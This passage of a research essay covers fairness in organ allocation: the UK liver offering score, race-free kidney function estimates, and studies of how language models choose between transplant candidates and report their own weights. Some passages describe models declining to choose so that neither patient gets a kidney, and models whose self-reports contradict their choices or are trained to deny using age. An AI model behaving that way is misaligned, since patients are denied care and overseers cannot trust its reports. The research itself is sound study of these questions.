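Constraining outcomes deals with that problem more directly. If life-years have their correct weight of 0.1, the software would add 1.6 to the older patient's score to give both patients an equal chance. Life-years would still decide between patients of the same age. A hospital could also choose a looser target, such as a minimum share of kidneys for people over 60. But adding points for age uses age, so a rule that strictly bars using age would also bar this remedy.

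### A liver score that favoured older patients

The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme did not exclude age, but it unintentionally favoured one age group. Since March 2018, it has used a computer to rank most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died of brain-stem death. The working group behind it wanted the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, meaning how much longer a patient is expected to live with a particular liver than without a transplant. The British Liver Trust explains that this is a compromise between treating the sickest patients first and giving livers to those who would live longest with them.

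The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues note. It covers only five years, because longer-term data were not available when the scheme began. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, points out that this limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. Suppose a 35-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live six months without one and 12 years with one. The younger patient gains 28 years and the older one 11.5. But within the first five years, the younger patient gains three years and the older one 4.5, so the older patient gets the liver.

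Researchers modelled the score for 1,808 patients from the transplant unit in Edinburgh and found the same pattern. Standard measures of liver disease showed that patients aged 60 or over were about as ill as those aged 25 to 49. But the median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. With a transplant, the median prediction was nearly 1,600 days for both groups, close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826. The median predicted benefit was therefore 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

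If older patients do die so much sooner without a transplant, they have a strong claim to go first. But the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%.

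Younger patients waited longer as a result. According to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, the BBC reported NHS figures showing that they waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. That may be true of livers offered by score, but when a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre chooses the recipient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

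Officials have already used one of the four remedies on another feature. In October 2022 they updated the estimates behind the score, and in May 2023 they set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, although it was a statistically significant predictor. Doing the same with age would stop the score from using it directly, but some of the other 20 facts about the patient probably carry information about age. The five-year limit would also remain, so the score would still leave out most of the years a young patient stands to gain. Removing the limit might reverse the advantage.

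Diagnosis is one such proxy. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, is typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties, and patients report unusually long waits. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's September 2025 response, a draft of the official review linked these waits to the weight given to age. The draft recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an "unadjusted variable". The charity also wants quality of life to count, since some patients wait for years in severe discomfort without being close to death.

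The change has been slow. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that two colleagues would lead its implementation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes a scheme that uses the benefit score.

### Taking race out of a kidney estimate

The problem was different in American medicine, where doctors estimated kidney function with formulas that explicitly included race. The formulas used the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and adjusted for age and sex. They also raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates*.

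A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. In the US, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time once their estimated function falls to 20 or below. If two patients, one of them Black, would each have an estimate of 18 without the race term, the term's 16% increase raises the Black patient's estimate to about 21. The Black patient then has to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time, while the other patient can start immediately. A transplant program that ranked patients by waiting time would pass on this disadvantage even if it had no information about race.

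In 2020, two kidney organisations formed a task force to reconsider the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force worked for ten months and recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. Deleting the term from the old equation would have lowered the estimates for Black patients and left everyone else's unchanged. Refitting instead finds new weights that work as well as possible for the whole population.

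On average, the new equation slightly overestimates kidney function in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people, according to *CYSTATIN C*. A low estimate helps a patient join the waiting list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of some drugs. Researchers disagree about how much the change reduced accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites one team that found only a modest bias after refitting and another that found larger errors when it left race out.

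Both teams saw a way to avoid choosing between an accurate estimate of kidney function and one that ignores race. Doctors can measure cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work, and including race made no difference to the accuracy of estimates based on it. The race term had made up for a weakness in the creatinine test, so a better test removes the reason for using race. The same approach could work for age wherever doctors can measure a patient's fitness instead of guessing it from a birth date, although better measurements cost money and take time.

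Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in June 2022, and its board voted unanimously that December to correct the waiting times, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Transplant programmes had to review their Black patients' old results, work out who would have qualified sooner without the race term, and apply for the missing time.

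To help hospitals find patients harmed by the race-based formula, the network gave them a file of everyone on the kidney list whose recorded race was Black, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. If hospitals had deleted race from their records when they dropped it from the formula, they would have struggled to find these patients. Black patients received extra waiting time only if a recalculated test result showed that their waiting time should have started earlier. Someone who opposes any use of race could still object to this correction.

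The correction was large, with a median award of 1.7 years of waiting time. Of the patients who received an award, 506 had a transplant within the policy's first six months, according to UNOS's *Median of 1.7 years of waiting time awarded to Black kidney candidates*. Some of them would have had a transplant anyway. A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues provides better evidence of the policy's effect. It linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). Programmes had until January 2024 to review existing patients, and OPTN guidance from that year tells them to check newly registered patients too.

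### Which inputs the public considers fair

In both cases, people who approve of an input might not approve if they knew what other information it carried. Early research on fair inputs mostly concerned criminal justice. Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked people which features an algorithm could fairly use to predict whether someone would commit another crime. They identified eight properties that seemed to guide the answers, including whether a feature is relevant, whether it is reliable and whether the person being assessed chose it. They could use a respondent's ratings of a feature on these properties to predict, with over 85% accuracy, whether that respondent would call its use fair.

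People still disagreed considerably about which features were fair. Since their ratings predicted their verdicts so well, part of the disagreement was probably about what the features are like, such as whether they help predict crime. New information could change such opinions.

The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) covers six studies of the inputs algorithms use. Respondents considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health. In one study, they generally opposed using race and gender to decide who should stay in jail before trial, but support rose substantially once they read that including these features could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. So people don't always object to a suspect feature itself, and many seem to care more about whom it harms.

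People might approve less of an acceptable input once they learn that it stands in for a suspect one. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a biased model. When the bias came through a proxy, telling people only that the model was biased had no detectable effect on their accuracy. When they were also told what the proxy was correlated with, their accuracy fell by about two percentage points. This suggests that the information affected their decisions, but lower accuracy does not show that they approved of the proxy any less.

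Some people in the British liver survey cared about why a transplant was predicted to fail as well as how likely it was to fail, but they may judge a proxy for age differently.

A survey about kidney allocation could test whether people object to counting age itself or to older patients losing out. It could ask whether software may use expected life-years, then explain that this would favor a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old about 83% of the time, and ask again. Respondents who change their minds care about older patients losing out, and deleting birth dates will not satisfy them. Those who still approve may object only to counting age for its own sake. To satisfy this second group, a designer has to make sure the figure is the 83% that expected life-years produce and not 96%, which requires knowing the ages of the people in the training data.

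## How language models weigh these features

Freedman and colleagues' fitted model contains a number for age that anyone can look up. A general-purpose language model has no such number, so a hospital that wants to know how it treats age or drinking has to describe many pairs of patients to it and count its answers, much as researchers do with people.

Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They reused questions from earlier kidney surveys to compare the models' answers with people's.

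### Where the models differ from people

The first set of questions came from McElfresh and colleagues' coin-flip study. It had 14 pairs of patients aged 18 to 90, who had up to two drinks a day and up to two dependents. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people had.

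The models weighed dependents differently, so a hospital's choice of model could determine whether having them helps a patient. Given two 32-year-olds who didn't drink, one with one dependent and one with two, GPT-4o always chose the patient with two. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with one dependent 92% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro split its answers almost evenly. When the choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o always chose the 18-year-old, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time.

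The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. People chose the less popular patient in a pair about 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time, depending on the model. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't reproduce the disagreement among many people.

The second set was Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs. Every model agreed with people on which two patients ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. The disagreements were in the middle, where age conflicts with drinking. The table shows how often two of the healthy patients won across all their comparisons.

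| Who chose | 30, heavy drinker | 70, light drinker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 68% |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients in the same order as people. Some of the other models chose almost entirely on the basis of one feature. Dickerson and colleagues say that both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lighter drinker, regardless of the other features. This is slightly too strong. If a model always chose the younger patient, every 30-year-old would win at least four of seven comparisons, or 57%, but DeepSeek-R1's least favoured 30-year-old won 53%.

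Giving age near-absolute priority is very different from giving it a large weight. People were almost evenly split between a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission and a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. A model that puts age first would choose the 30-year-old despite the drinking and the cancer, and might do so even if the 30-year-old had a much worse illness.

A third set of questions, from Boerstler and colleagues' study of unstable answers, included more contentious features. The models agreed with people when every feature favored the same patient. In the contested pairs, most models often chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. They tended to count serious crimes against a patient even when people thought that having child dependents or drinking less outweighed the crimes. They also gave more weight than people did to how many hours a patient could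 work after the transplant.

### Priorities that change with the conversation

In most of these experiments, each model could see its earlier answers, as human respondents can remember theirs. Dickerson and colleagues also asked each question in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had tended to put drinking ahead of age, then put age strictly first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker and both were in the same health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever one was labeled Patient A.

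Swapping the order of the two patients changed which one Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred in five of the 14 pairs, and changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference in none. Across the models, nearly all such changes involved pairs that differed in dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers leaned toward childless patients under one arrangement of the questions, which does not show that it values those patients more.

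One apparent instability in the models' choices is probably an error. When the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, most models completely reversed their choices in the same two pairs. At the usual setting, GPT-4o always chose a patient who had one drink a day over one who had two. At the lowest and highest settings, it never did. More randomness should make answers more mixed, and less should make them more uniform, but neither should reverse them. The two patients may have been swapped in the reruns.

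When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely used it, whereas people in the original study flipped in 30% of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the most of any model, but still much less often than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

### Training a model on people's choices

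A designer who dislikes these results can try *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models using the choices of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained the models on 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other ten from each person.

Before training, the models correctly predicted between 54% and 58% of the choices, where guessing would get 50%. After training, they predicted between 69% and 77%. Qwen 3 14B improved the most, by 19 percentage points. A simple decision tree that uses only the patients' ages, drinking and dependents did about as well, at 78%. No system can reach 100% on this test, because the respondents disagreed with one another and the input doesn't identify the respondent.

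The training also changed which features the models used. Before it, they chose lighter drinkers less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. They also became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents.

This change improves the model if the aim is to match people's choices, but makes it worse if dependents should not count. A model that ignored dependents, as that principle requires, would get a lower accuracy score. The training examples also contain no stated judgments. Some of the 132 people may have thought it unfair to favour parents, but the models had no way of learning that.

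Removing the weight on dependents after training is harder in a language model than in a survey model, where the designer can set one number to zero. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of additional numbers. A designer can delete the whole set, but no single number in it represents dependents. Leaving dependents out of the training examples might not work either. A survey model has no weight for a feature that the survey omitted, but a language model already has some tendency to favour or disfavour parents and may act on it whenever a patient's file mentions children.

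Fine-tuning taught the models roughly how often people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, but not which cases lead people to do so. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had.

Showing a model one person's past choices was even less effective. The researchers gave larger models 20 of a respondent's decisions and asked them to predict the other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while GPT-4o's fell from 61% to 57%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 examples reached 77%, so the examples contained usable information about what the person cared about.

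### Newer models and patients with bad habits

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, most of them from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, so the researchers tested those both ways, for 19 configurations in total. They used the kidney scenarios from Chan's team, in which one patient has a history of drinking, smoking or drug use and the other doesn't.

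| | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient responsible for the habit (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| Patient responsible for the disease (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Patient responsible for missing out on the kidney (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| Kidney to the patient without the habit | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

The reasoning models' views of responsibility were almost identical to people's, but they made different decisions. Most configurations allocated nearly every kidney at random. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on the habit, the models averaged 5.6 out of 7, while people averaged 3.9.

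Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4-mini were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to the patient without the habit almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini's choices were the closest to people's overall, but it gave the kidney to the patient *with* the habit about a fifth of the time, compared with 3% for people.

Letting models reason first raised their ratings of responsibility in most cases and made random choices slightly more common, from 82% to 88%. Two models accounted for most of that shift. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 33% of kidneys to the patient without the habit when reasoning was off and 2% when it was on.

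Hosseini and colleagues also report that models give much more weight than people do to whether the patient could have known the risks. In the original study, what the patients knew or could have known affected both how much people blamed them and who got the kidney, so Hosseini and colleagues go too far in saying that the study found no significant effect of knowledge on people.

The models reacted more strongly than people to whether the patients had known the risk. The share of kidneys they gave to the patient without the habit fell from 24% when the patients had known the risk to 7.5% when they couldn't easily have known. That is a drop of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 9 for people. On the seven-point scale, the models' rating of the patient's responsibility for the habit itself fell from 6.4 to 3.9, while people's stayed at about 5.9.

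Hosseini and colleagues see "textbook" respect for informed consent in this, but people's answer seems more sensible. Someone who doesn't know that smoking can damage the kidneys has still chosen to smoke, so their ignorance is a better excuse for the kidney failure than for the smoking.

### Why one group of models chose and the other tossed a coin

Models rarely flipped a coin in the older study and usually chose at random in the newer one. The wording of the option explains little of this difference. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" for five of their models, those models chose the option 74% of the time instead of 79%.

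Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the features that distinguished the patients. In the older study, patients differed in features such as age, dependents and general health, which many people consider legitimate grounds for a decision, while the patients in their own study differed only in a past habit. But in nine of the 14 pairs from the coin-flip study, the patients also differed in only one feature, and in three of those nine it was drinking. The models still usually picked the lighter drinker, so the number of features can't be the main reason.

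A more likely explanation is that the older and newer scenarios gave different information about the patients' prospects. The older descriptions gave the number of drinks before diagnosis, so the models could infer that a heavier drinker would do worse. In the newer scenarios, both patients had the same prospects, so blame was almost the only reason to consider the habit.

Hosseini and colleagues' questions about hip replacements offer a little support. In those scenarios, smoking made infection after surgery more likely but didn't cause the disease. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer question about smokers, yet gave the hip operation to the non-smoker 85% of the time. Most models didn't show this pattern, and the difference between the three treatments was not statistically significant.

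The studies also tested different models, except for Llama 3.3 70B, and companies may have trained the newer models to be more careful about fairness. The conversation format also mattered, since random choices fell from 83% to 64% when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question separately instead of in one long conversation about many such patients. Neither team gave the newer models the older pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions.

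Hosseini and colleagues varied only patients' harmful habits and what patients knew about those habits, so their findings do not show that newer models treat all patients equally. They warn that the findings may not extend to age, disability or social role.

### How many lives in one country equal one in another?

Other researchers have looked for the value that models place on lives outside hospitals. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated a score, or utility, for each outcome. For lives in each country, they fitted a curve that relates the score to the number of lives, N. A logarithmic curve of this kind has the form

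U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where a and b are numbers fitted separately for each country. Two groups of lives are "worth" the same to the model when their scores are equal. Suppose that a is 1 for both countries, while b is 0 for the first and 1.1 for the second. One life in the second country then scores 1.1, and the first country needs about three lives to match it, because ln(3) is about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but the researchers did find that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

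Hardly anyone would defend using nationality in this way. The model may have used it as a proxy for how badly off people are, but saving a life matters equally in either country, and people would expect anyone who ranked patients like this to stop.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether such rankings are a property of the model. The study tested five models on the same choices in different settings. A model might choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task, as in earlier work. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions.

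The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, but the order within a category could change a great deal, and human lives was among the least stable categories. One Qwen model's rankings of human-life outcomes had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two settings that differed most, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of these outcomes were much more stable, at 0.96, though its rankings overall changed the most of the five models.

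Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed by a factor of 2.47 between the two most extreme of the five settings. The typical difference between any two settings was a factor of about 1.55. They calculated their rates differently, by dividing one score by another, which gives unstable results when a score is close to zero. They didn't test GPT-4o, so its ranking of Americans, Chinese and Pakistanis could be steadier than these results suggest.

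It is also unclear why the setting matters. When a model writes a Reddit post, it may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. The reason makes no difference to a patient. If a hospital tests a model with bare questions and then uses it to draft letters or summarise files, the test may not show how the model will rank people.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) discusses age and social worth in lifeboat dilemmas, where some answers named an artist or a grandmother as the least useful person aboard. These answers repeat the Seattle committee's mistake of ranking people by usefulness, though the question invited such a ranking. The paper recommends swapping the demographic labels and offering random selection as an answer.

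### Out of step with the public, or right to disagree?

On one reading, the newer models' random choices show that they are misaligned with the public. A public hospital that consulted one of them would replace the judgment of the people it serves with a rule they never approved. Doctors might not notice. Hosseini and colleagues worry that when a model's output affirms that a patient is responsible for the disease, a doctor will expect its recommendation to reflect that.

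On the other reading, the models' choices reflect a defensible principle, that patients with equal prospects deserve equal chances whatever they did in the past. Hosseini and colleagues don't take sides, and note that no consensus supports allocating treatment by behaviour.

People's average rating of unfairness was neutral, so the models' output conflicts with the public's stated judgments as well as its choices. The data therefore don't support the claim that the models apply principles people state but don't follow, and anyone who defends the models has to defend the principle on its merits.

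*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticizes attempts to infer from Moral Machine answers how much people value different victims. If a culture values an ethnic minority less, the inferred values will reflect that. Designers can leave ethnicity out of the questions, but that is itself an ethical decision, and the resulting values neither describe the culture accurately nor represent a position that anyone has argued for. By the same reasoning, a mismatch with public choices doesn't by itself show that a model's judgments are wrong.

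It is less certain whether the models apply a principle at all. Their fairness ratings fit their decisions, which is some evidence that they do. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 279 cases where a model had rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these cases, the text referred to the patient's responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. However, a program sorted the texts by keyword, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

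Another result suggests that the models are avoiding the choice. When the third option was "decline to choose", which gives neither patient a chance of the kidney, five of the models still took it 59% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the third option in every case, however the researchers worded it. A model committed to equal chances should treat tossing a coin differently from declining to choose. Training that discourages discriminatory-sounding answers could produce the random choices, the fairness ratings and the written reasons, so the agreement among them doesn't rule out avoidance.

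Whether to retrain the models depends on which reading is right. If the models are misaligned, a designer could fine-tune them on the choices of Chan's respondents. Because models strongly favour the most common answer, the fine-tuned system might pass over the former drinker every time, although almost a third of people's answers did not. If the models are right, that training would remove a good rule, and the change would be wrongly measured as an improvement in accuracy.

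A developer can reduce the uncertainty by publishing what its models should do, but only if the rule is specific. A hospital can't tell from a general commitment to fairness whether a model may use past drinking to break a tie between patients. Without a specific rule, a hospital that likes the model's random choices has no assurance that the next version will also choose at random.

The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested generally chose the younger of two otherwise identical patients, as most people did. Someone who wants AI systems to follow the public would see no need to change this, but someone who thinks that age alone should not count would object to both the models' choices and the majority's.

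## How to test which rule a system has learned

A system that gives the kidney to the 30-year-old instead of the 70-year-old could be following one of several rules. It may follow the tradeoffs in people's choices, which count against the older patient both for being old and for having fewer years to gain. It may ignore age itself but count things that go with age, such as the years a patient stands to gain. Or it may apply a principle of equal treatment, in which neither age nor years to gain affects a patient's claim, and have picked the younger patient only because it had to choose one.

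A tester needs questions on which these rules give different answers. The table uses the same invented weights as the example of the deleted birth dates, 0.1 log-odds for each life-year gained and −0.04 for each year of age.

| Test | Follows people's tradeoffs | Equal treatment | Ignores age, uses proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients of 30 and 70, nothing said about prognosis | Younger patient | Even split | Younger patient, since age suggests more years to gain |
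| Same pair, with equal prognosis stated | Younger patient | Even split | Even split |
| Ages hidden; one patient gains 26 years, the other 10 | Patient who gains 26 | Even split | Patient who gains 26 |
| Same prognosis, with a coin toss as a third answer | Seldom tosses | Tosses, but won't "decline to choose" | Tosses or splits evenly |
| Patients of 50 and 70; the older one's gain rises step by step | Switches to the older patient at 8 extra years | Never switches | Switches as soon as the older patient gains more |
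| System told that the public favours older patients | Switches if it defers to the public, but not if it only copied past choices | Even split | No change |
| A suspect feature that the training left out, such as religion | No learned weight, so hard to predict | Even split | Even split, unless religion hints at prognosis |

A tester with time for only one of these tests should state that the patients' prognoses are equal, because only a system that counts age itself will still favour the younger patient. To check that the system takes the statement into account, the tester can change the stated life-years while keeping the ages the same. If the system's choices don't change, it may be ignoring the information.

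Telling a system that the prognosis is equal is a different test from leaving the prognosis out, because a system can guess at a deleted fact. This is why the first two rows of the table have different predictions for a system that uses proxies. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used both tests on choices between drugs described by four attributes. (This is Gabriel Freedman, not the author of the kidney survey.) They set an attribute to "medium" for both drugs in one version and deleted it in the other.

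Raising the older patient's advantage shows whether a system gives age a large weight or absolute priority. With the weights above, being 20 years younger adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which 8 extra life-years for the older patient cancel out. A system that always puts the younger patient first will never switch, however much the older one would gain.

A test that tells the system what the public thinks needs a control, because a language model may go along with almost any opinion in its instructions. The tester could attribute the same view to the members of a chess club. If the system's choices change just as much, it isn't deferring to the public in particular. If the public's view doesn't change the choices, the result is also hard to interpret. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions, and many models then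 made choices that fitted the ranking less well than before. A model can therefore fail to act on a view for reasons unrelated to whose view it is.

A tester can check whether a system has learned a general principle or only a list of weights by adding a feature that the training left out. If a designer fine-tunes a model on choices between patients based on age, drinking and dependents, the tester can add the patients' religion. The tester should also run the same test on the model from before fine-tuning, because its developer may already have trained it to disregard religion.

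### One test in full

Suppose a tester describes pairs of patients who hardly drink and have no other major health problem. A computer randomly picks each patient's age (30, 40, 50, 60 or 70), the life-years that a transplant would add (5, 10, 15 or 20) and the years already spent waiting (1 to 10). It picks each value independently, so a 70-year-old is as likely as a 30-year-old to gain 20 years. This lets the tester measure the weight the system gives to age separately from the weight it gives to life-years.

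The system chooses one patient from each pair, and the tester fits the kind of model that Keswani and colleagues fitted to people's choices:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = c + β_age × (age of A − age of B) + β_life × (life-years of A − life-years of B) + β_wait × (waiting time of A − waiting time of B)

The constant c captures any tendency to choose the patient who appears first. The predictions below rest on the assumptions that people give a year of waiting the same weight as a life-year and that waiting time is unrelated to age.

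| Rule | β_age | β_life | β_wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows people's tradeoffs | −0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equal treatment, apart from waiting time | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Uses proxies, with the weight people gave to life-years | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uses proxies, after training on data without ages | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The test includes waiting time partly to catch a system that answers at random. Such a system would have zero weight for age and life-years, just like one that treats patients equally, but it would also have zero weight for waiting time.

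Waiting time also provides a scale for the other weights. Language models' uniform answers make all the weights larger, so the tester should compare the ratios between weights. For example, a model that follows people's tradeoffs but hardly ever varies its answers might have weights of −0.4, 1 and 1. If life-years count twice as much as waiting time for the model but equally for people, the model has probably learned a penalty for age. When one rule fits every answer perfectly, ordinary regression has no finite solution, because increasing the weights always improves the fit. The tester then needs a version that penalises large weights.

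With 800 independent pairs and people's weights, the standard error (the typical error in an estimate) is about 0.004 for age, 0.01 for life-years and 0.02 for waiting time. A weight of −0.04 for age would be easy to detect. An estimate of zero would be less conclusive, because the true weight could still be about −0.008. A weight of that size would give the kidney to the younger patient 58% of the time when the age gap is 40 years.

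To look for a preference that small, the tester can go back to matched pairs of patients aged 30 and 70 with the same prognosis and waiting time. If the true share of choices for the younger patient is p, the number of pairs needed to tell it from 50% is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. A system that gave age as much weight as people do would choose the younger patient 83% of the time, and about 16 pairs would be enough to detect this. Detecting a share of 60% takes about 190 pairs, and detecting a share of 55% takes about 780.

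Researchers have found preferences of roughly this size in language models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and most of the hidden preferences it detected shifted acceptance rates by 2 to 6 percentage points. The study used 766 to 2,500 files for each feature. It also applied a stricter threshold when it tested more features, because anyone who tests enough features will find an apparent preference by chance. A hospital that tests 20 features this way would accept a false-alarm risk of 0.25% for each, and would need about 1,490 pairs to detect a share of 55%.

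### Why repeated answers are not new cases

The 780 pairs have to be independent, so repeating one pair 780 times is not enough. Dickerson and colleagues collected 840 answers from each model, but these covered only 14 pairs. That many answers is plenty for measuring how consistently a model answers those pairs, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat other patients.

If a tester asks about each pair m times and answers to the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth about

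N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the tester asks ten times about each of 80 pairs, and ρ is 0.9 because the model nearly always repeats itself. The 800 answers are then worth about 88. Hosseini and colleagues ran each question ten times and based their main comparisons on averages for each model configuration, so that ten nearly identical answers would not pass for ten observations.

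Rewording one file in several ways doesn't solve the problem either. Freedman and Toni got 1,200 responses from each model on each topic, but these came from only 100 problems, each with four layouts and three answers per layout. The layouts help show whether order matters, but the number of problems limits conclusions about new cases. For the kidney test, the tester should write 780 pairs that vary in details such as diagnosis, occupation and hospital, while the two patients within each pair differ only in age. Each pair should go into a new conversation, because a model may repeat the pattern of earlier answers in the same conversation.

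Choosing the younger patient in 50% of pairs does not prove that a model treats young and old patients equally. A model that always picks Patient A will reach 50% if the younger patient comes first in half of the pairs. A model that favours the young in heart disease and the old in diabetes could also average 50%. The tester can detect the first problem by asking about some pairs in both orders, and the second by looking at each diagnosis separately.

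### Asking the system what it does

Asking the system how much weight it gives to age would be much quicker. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether such answers are accurate. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo, and gave each random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

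The models learned to choose much as the characters would. When the researchers asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices, where 1 is a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the same models scored about zero, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best result for people that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

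A hospital should not rely on such a report without checking it. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the weights, and ceiling height, unlike age, isn't a suspect feature. A developer may also have trained a model to report that age makes no difference, and that training could change the model's reports without changing whom it selects.

A model can make good choices and still report inaccurately how it makes them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared two copies of one model from different stages of the same training. The early copy's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In the later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. Two smaller models learned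 the choices well, but by the end their reports tended to contradict those choices.

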